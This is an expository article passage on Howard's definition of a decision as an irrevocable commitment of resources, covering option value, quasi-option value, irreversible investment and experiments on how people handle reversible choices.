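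A commitment works by attaching a penalty to departing from the plan. Suppose a smoker deposits $100 that she will get back only if a test in six months finds no nicotine. In Howard's sense, she has decided to put $100 at risk, but she has not decided to quit, because she can still smoke. Each time she is tempted, she faces a new decision, in which smoking could lose her the $100. The deposit should stop her if giving in would be worth $60 to her, but if it would be worth $150, she will smoke and lose the money.

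### Commitment in organisations

In a company, the people who choose a plan are often not the people who must carry it out. Howard's colleagues faced this problem at the Strategic Decisions Group, a consulting firm he helped found in 1981. One of their main clients was Myron Tribus, a former dean of engineering who had moved to Xerox. Matheson recalls that Tribus became a convert to "total quality management", W. Edwards Deming's approach to running organisations, and challenged the firm's leaders about how they worked. Decision analysis had focused on finding the best action under uncertainty. Tribus helped establish a broader practice called decision quality, whose practitioners recognised that "clarity of intent is distinct from commitment to action".

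Brown learned something similar in 1961, in one of his first projects. He advised the European vice-president of Stanley Tools to put a new regional headquarters in southern Germany, using a model based on the economic criteria the vice-president had given him. The vice-president chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children, which he had not mentioned as a criterion. According to Matheson, large organisations need wide participation and a way of resolving conflicts before the people involved will truly commit to acting.

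Formal planning does not necessarily produce that commitment. Drawing on a survey of 156 large companies, Michael Mankins and Richard Steele argued in *Stop making plans; start making decisions* (2006) that strategic planning usually has little influence on strategy. Companies tend to plan annually, one business unit at a time, but executives make important strategic decisions as issues arise and across several units at once. A company can therefore have a complete strategic plan while its executives commit money to things outside it.

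An announcement can still become hard to reverse before the company signs anything. Suppose a board approves a $5 million factory in March and plans to sign the building contract in June. In April, the personnel department hires two engineers to run the factory, and a supplier turns down other work to keep capacity free. If the board cancels in May, it still has the $5 million, but it must pay off the engineers and has damaged its reputation with the supplier. Some of the company's resources were irrevocably allocated in April, because the personnel department and the supplier treated the board's intention as a decision.

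## Reversibility and the value of keeping options open

Howard defines a decision by the resources it irrevocably commits, so an analyst using his definition has reason to ask which later choices each alternative would rule out, as well as what it would return. Two alternatives can have the same average return but leave a person with very different choices afterwards. If the board in the factory example signs its building contract in June, it can no longer spend that money on anything else without paying to get out of the contract. Waiting until September would leave it free to build or not, but the delay only helps if the board might learn something by then that would change its mind.

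### Options and alternatives

Howard used the word "option" for an alternative that leaves a later choice open. He wrote a chapter called "Options" for the 1996 book *Wise Choices*, and in *Speaking of Decisions* he defined an option as "an alternative that provides a new decision situation after the revelation of information". GDRC's lexicon gives the example of an oil company. Spending the money to drill a well now is simply an alternative, while paying now to reserve the right to drill after geological tests is also an option.

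Smith preferred to call the later decision itself the option. He pointed out that people speak of an option clause in a contract without calling the whole contract an option, and that they talk of "keeping our options open". Smith's usage is closer to ordinary English, but Howard's makes it clearer that somebody has to choose the option now and may have to pay for it. The oil company can't get its reservation fee back, so paying to keep its options open is also a decision in Howard's sense.

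### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million. The plant will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal probability. The company will learn which next year, whether or not it has built the plant. It cares only about average returns and values a dollar next year the same as a dollar now.

If the company builds now, the plant is worth $120 million on average, so the expected profit is $20 million. If it waits, it will build only in the good case, making $80 million half the time and nothing the other half, or $40 million on average. The option value, which is the gain from being able to decide after the news, is $20 million, so waiting pays if the delay costs less than that. A manager who compared building now only with never building would miss this, because building now looks profitable.

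Howard priced information by imagining a clairvoyant who could answer factual questions about the future. The value of clairvoyance is the most that somebody should pay for an answer before deciding. The company expects $20 million without the clairvoyant and $40 million with one, so it should pay up to $20 million. This equals the option value because the clairvoyant would tell the company today what it could learn by waiting a year at no cost. In his response to his critics, Howard also discussed why a clairvoyant cannot provide probabilities. The clairvoyant knows what the plant will be worth, so the 50 percent probability describes only the company's uncertainty.

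The gain from waiting shrinks if the company can undo its choice. Suppose it can resell the plant for *s* million dollars after the news, where *s* is at most 100. In the good case it earns $80 million whether it built early or waited. In the bad case, waiting saves the $100 million cost, while building early leaves the company with the plant or the resale price, whichever is worth more. So, in millions of dollars:

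*gain from waiting = ½ × [100 − max(60, s)]*

If the resale price is $80 million, reversing the decision costs $20 million and the gain from waiting is $10 million. For any resale price between $60 million and $100 million, the gain is the reversal cost multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Below $60 million, the company would rather keep a disappointing plant than sell it.

The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the gain changes with the resale price and with what the plant might be worth. The delay itself costs nothing.

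| Possible worth of plant | Resale price | Expected profit, building now | Expected profit, waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 or 60 | None | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 180 or 60 | 80 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 180 or 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 200 or 40 | None | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 180 or 110 | None | 45 | 45 | 0 |

A wider spread of outcomes makes waiting more valuable, because the company gains more in the good case and can still avoid the bad one by not building. But uncertainty makes waiting valuable only if the news could change the company's decision. If the plant would be worth either $180 million or $110 million, the company would build it in both cases, so the news can't improve its choice.

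If the company can resell the plant, building now is also an option in Howard's sense, because the company can decide whether to sell after it hears the news. An analyst therefore has to compare the later decisions each alternative leaves open, rather than just label one "flexible" and the other "irreversible".

### The economics of irreversible investment

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to the choice of whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. A planner can develop preserved land later but cannot restore wilderness after developing it, so developing now gives up the chance to use what people learn afterwards. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation is worth more than it appears in an analysis that ignores this learning.

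Economists call the extra value of keeping options open quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's result holds even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes, whereas earlier work had attributed option value to people's dislike of risk. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, accounting for it can make a significant difference to decisions, though how much a delay gains is an empirical question.

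Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty helped to spread the related idea of option value, which had developed separately in finance. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how their option value relates to quasi-option value, which he traces to Henry's 1974 work and his own work with Arrow. The two values can be equal, as they are for the plant, but they can also differ.

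Suppose a plant built now would earn an extra $5 million before the news arrives. Arrow and Fisher compare waiting and getting the news ($40 million) to waiting without getting it ($20 million), so quasi-option value is still $20 million. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting and getting the news to building at once, which is now worth $25 million, so they would put the gain at $15 million. The company needs the $15 million figure to decide whether to wait, because it accounts for the $5 million lost by delaying. The news is also worth only $15 million to the company, because the company would build at once if it expected no news. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed more generally that Arrow and Fisher's option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole.

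Financial economists often value an option from market prices rather than from the owner's probabilities, which can seem to conflict with decision analysis. Suppose investors can buy a share that pays $180 million if the plant would succeed and $60 million if it would not. The share pays $120 million on average but sells for $108 million because investors dislike the risk.

The company could buy two-thirds of that share for $72 million, borrowing $40 million of the price at no interest. After repaying the loan, it would have $80 million in the good case and nothing in the bad case, the same as if it had waited and built only after good news. This costs $32 million of its own money, so it shouldn't pay more than that for the right to build later, even though the right returns $40 million on average.

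A decision analyst who left out the share would value the right at $40 million, but one who counted buying the share among the company's alternatives would get $32 million, the same as the financial economist. The methods therefore agree if the analyst includes everything the company can trade. For many decisions, such as whether to develop a wilderness, no such share exists, and the analyst has to rely on someone's judgment of the probabilities.

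### When to avoid hard-to-reverse choices

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) applies the same reasoning to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement was not closely tied to any political party and could have allied itself with one fairly easily, but it would then have struggled to win back its neutral reputation. Similarly, a small movement can try to grow, but once large it can hardly shrink without serious damage. The essay defines the reversibility of a choice as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, and recommends avoiding or delaying hard-to-reverse choices in many cases where uncertainty is high. It adds that people tend to imagine too few possible futures, so they may underestimate how many opportunities a choice will close off.

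The essay also argues that a movement that lasts long enough will almost certainly take a hard-to-reverse step if it keeps getting the opportunity. With a 2 percent chance each year, for example, the chance that it has taken the step is 64 percent after 50 years and 87 percent after 100. The conclusion follows only if the yearly chance never falls towards zero.

A group is at particular risk when any one member can take an irreversible step for everyone, as when one guest reveals a surprise party. If each of ten members independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking the step wise, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse and suggest that members agree not to act alone against the group's wishes. This could also lower the yearly chance of a step that most members would regret.

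The reversible choice is not always better. According to the essay, a large enough advantage in expected value can justify an irreversible one. Reversibility also has no value if people will never learn which choice was better, and the OECD likewise sees no gain from delay when people cannot resolve their ignorance.

Waiting can also close off an alternative. If a rival might take the company's site during the year, the expected profit from waiting falls. A 30 percent chance of losing the site reduces it to 0.7 × $40 million, or $28 million, which is still more than the $20 million from building now. If the chance of losing the site is above 50 percent, the company should build now. Sometimes the effects of waiting are hard to reverse. A power company that delays buying pollution filters avoids an expense it could not recover, but the pollution may meanwhile wipe out the fish in a lake.

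The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If the company can find out what a plant is worth only by running one, it will learn nothing by waiting a year and might do better to commit a little money irrevocably. If an $8 million pilot plant would reveal the answer, the company could expect $40 million minus $8 million, or $32 million, more than it would make by building the full plant immediately.

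The prospect of learning can even be a reason to use up more of a resource now. Suppose a village has 30 units of stored water, each worth $1 if used today. Next month either the east field or the west field, with equal probability, will need 10 units to save a crop worth $50. If the village must divide its reserve between the fields before it knows which needs water, it should keep 20 units, 10 for each field. If it will find out first, it needs to keep only 10, so it can irrevocably use 20 units today instead of 10.

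This could not happen if the village had to save either all its water or none. Hanemann similarly found in 1989 that some conclusions about Arrow and Fisher's problem change when a developer can choose how much to develop.

### How people handle reversible choices

People often like being able to change their minds, but having that option can make them less satisfied with what they choose. Gilbert and Ebert taught a photography course to 64 Harvard students (*Decisions and Revisions*, 2002). Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice.

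A few days later, students' preference for the print they had kept had grown more among the 13 whose choice was final than among the 12 who could swap. If the chance to swap made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 3 percent of the time. Gilbert and Ebert asked other students to predict how they would feel, and these students did not expect the chance to swap to matter. Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis.

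The students knew the terms before they chose, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert addressed this possibility in a laboratory experiment with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The students learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students who could not exchange it ranked it 0.7 places higher on average, while the 15 who could had hardly changed their ranking. Yet when Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, 66 percent said they would prefer the version that allowed exchanges.

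Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people look for the good in what they can't change but keep looking for faults in what they might return. Their two experiments provide only weak evidence for this, because the groups were small and the differences barely reached statistical significance. In the poster experiment, 12 of the 29 students who reported their later feelings had chosen the poster they ranked lower, so the rankings were only a rough guide to what they wanted.

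*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, which also reviews later research, describes as unequivocal the finding that reversible decisions bring less satisfaction and more regret. Science Norway reports a related experiment in which 109 students proposed how to split a sum of money with a computer, and half of them could revise their proposal. Changing their minds seemed to leave students less content even when they ended up with a good result. However, these students chose to revise their proposals and may have been less content from the start.

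An analyst can subtract any lost satisfaction from the value of the option to reverse a decision. Someone choosing between two similar posters has little to gain from an exchange, so even a small loss of enjoyment could outweigh that gain. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the balance is different when someone must choose a home, a job or a spouse while knowing little about the alternatives, because a bad mistake is then much more likely.

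Shin and Ariely (2004) found in *Keeping Doors Open* that people will also give up money to preserve options worth little to them. They designed a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click earned a small, varying amount of money. Players had a fixed number of clicks and used one each time they changed rooms. All the doors stayed open for some players, but for others the doors to unused rooms shrank with every click and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit.

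In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each, and every room paid an average of 3 cents a click. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors stayed open. They earned 14 percent less than they would have by staying in one room, while the other players earned 8 percent less. The players did not know at the start that the rooms paid equally well, so some of this switching was a sensible way to learn. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) based their version of the game on this kind of choice between exploiting what one knows and exploring alternatives that might be better.

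A need to learn doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. In a second experiment with 105 players, Shin and Ariely told some of them that all the rooms had the same average payoff. These players changed rooms less often than the others, but vanishing doors still made them switch more. In a third experiment, some of the 86 players also had to pay 3 cents for each switch, and the threat of losing doors again led to more switching. Shin and Ariely say this fee doubled the cost of a switch, but they list an average payoff of 10 cents a click, so the fee would have raised the cost by only about 30 percent. In another run of the basic game, where the rooms had different average payoffs, 35 players switched an average of 10.1 times with vanishing doors and 4.3 times without.

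Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment is the most relevant to Howard's definition. Some of its 91 players could bring back a vanished door for 0, 6 or 30 cents. Those who could do so for free lost nothing when a door vanished, because they could still return to the room at no extra cost. They still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that the players disliked seeing a door disappear, rather than wanting the flexibility it gave them. Under Howard's definition, letting one of these doors vanish would have committed no resources, while each click used to keep it open was irrevocably spent.
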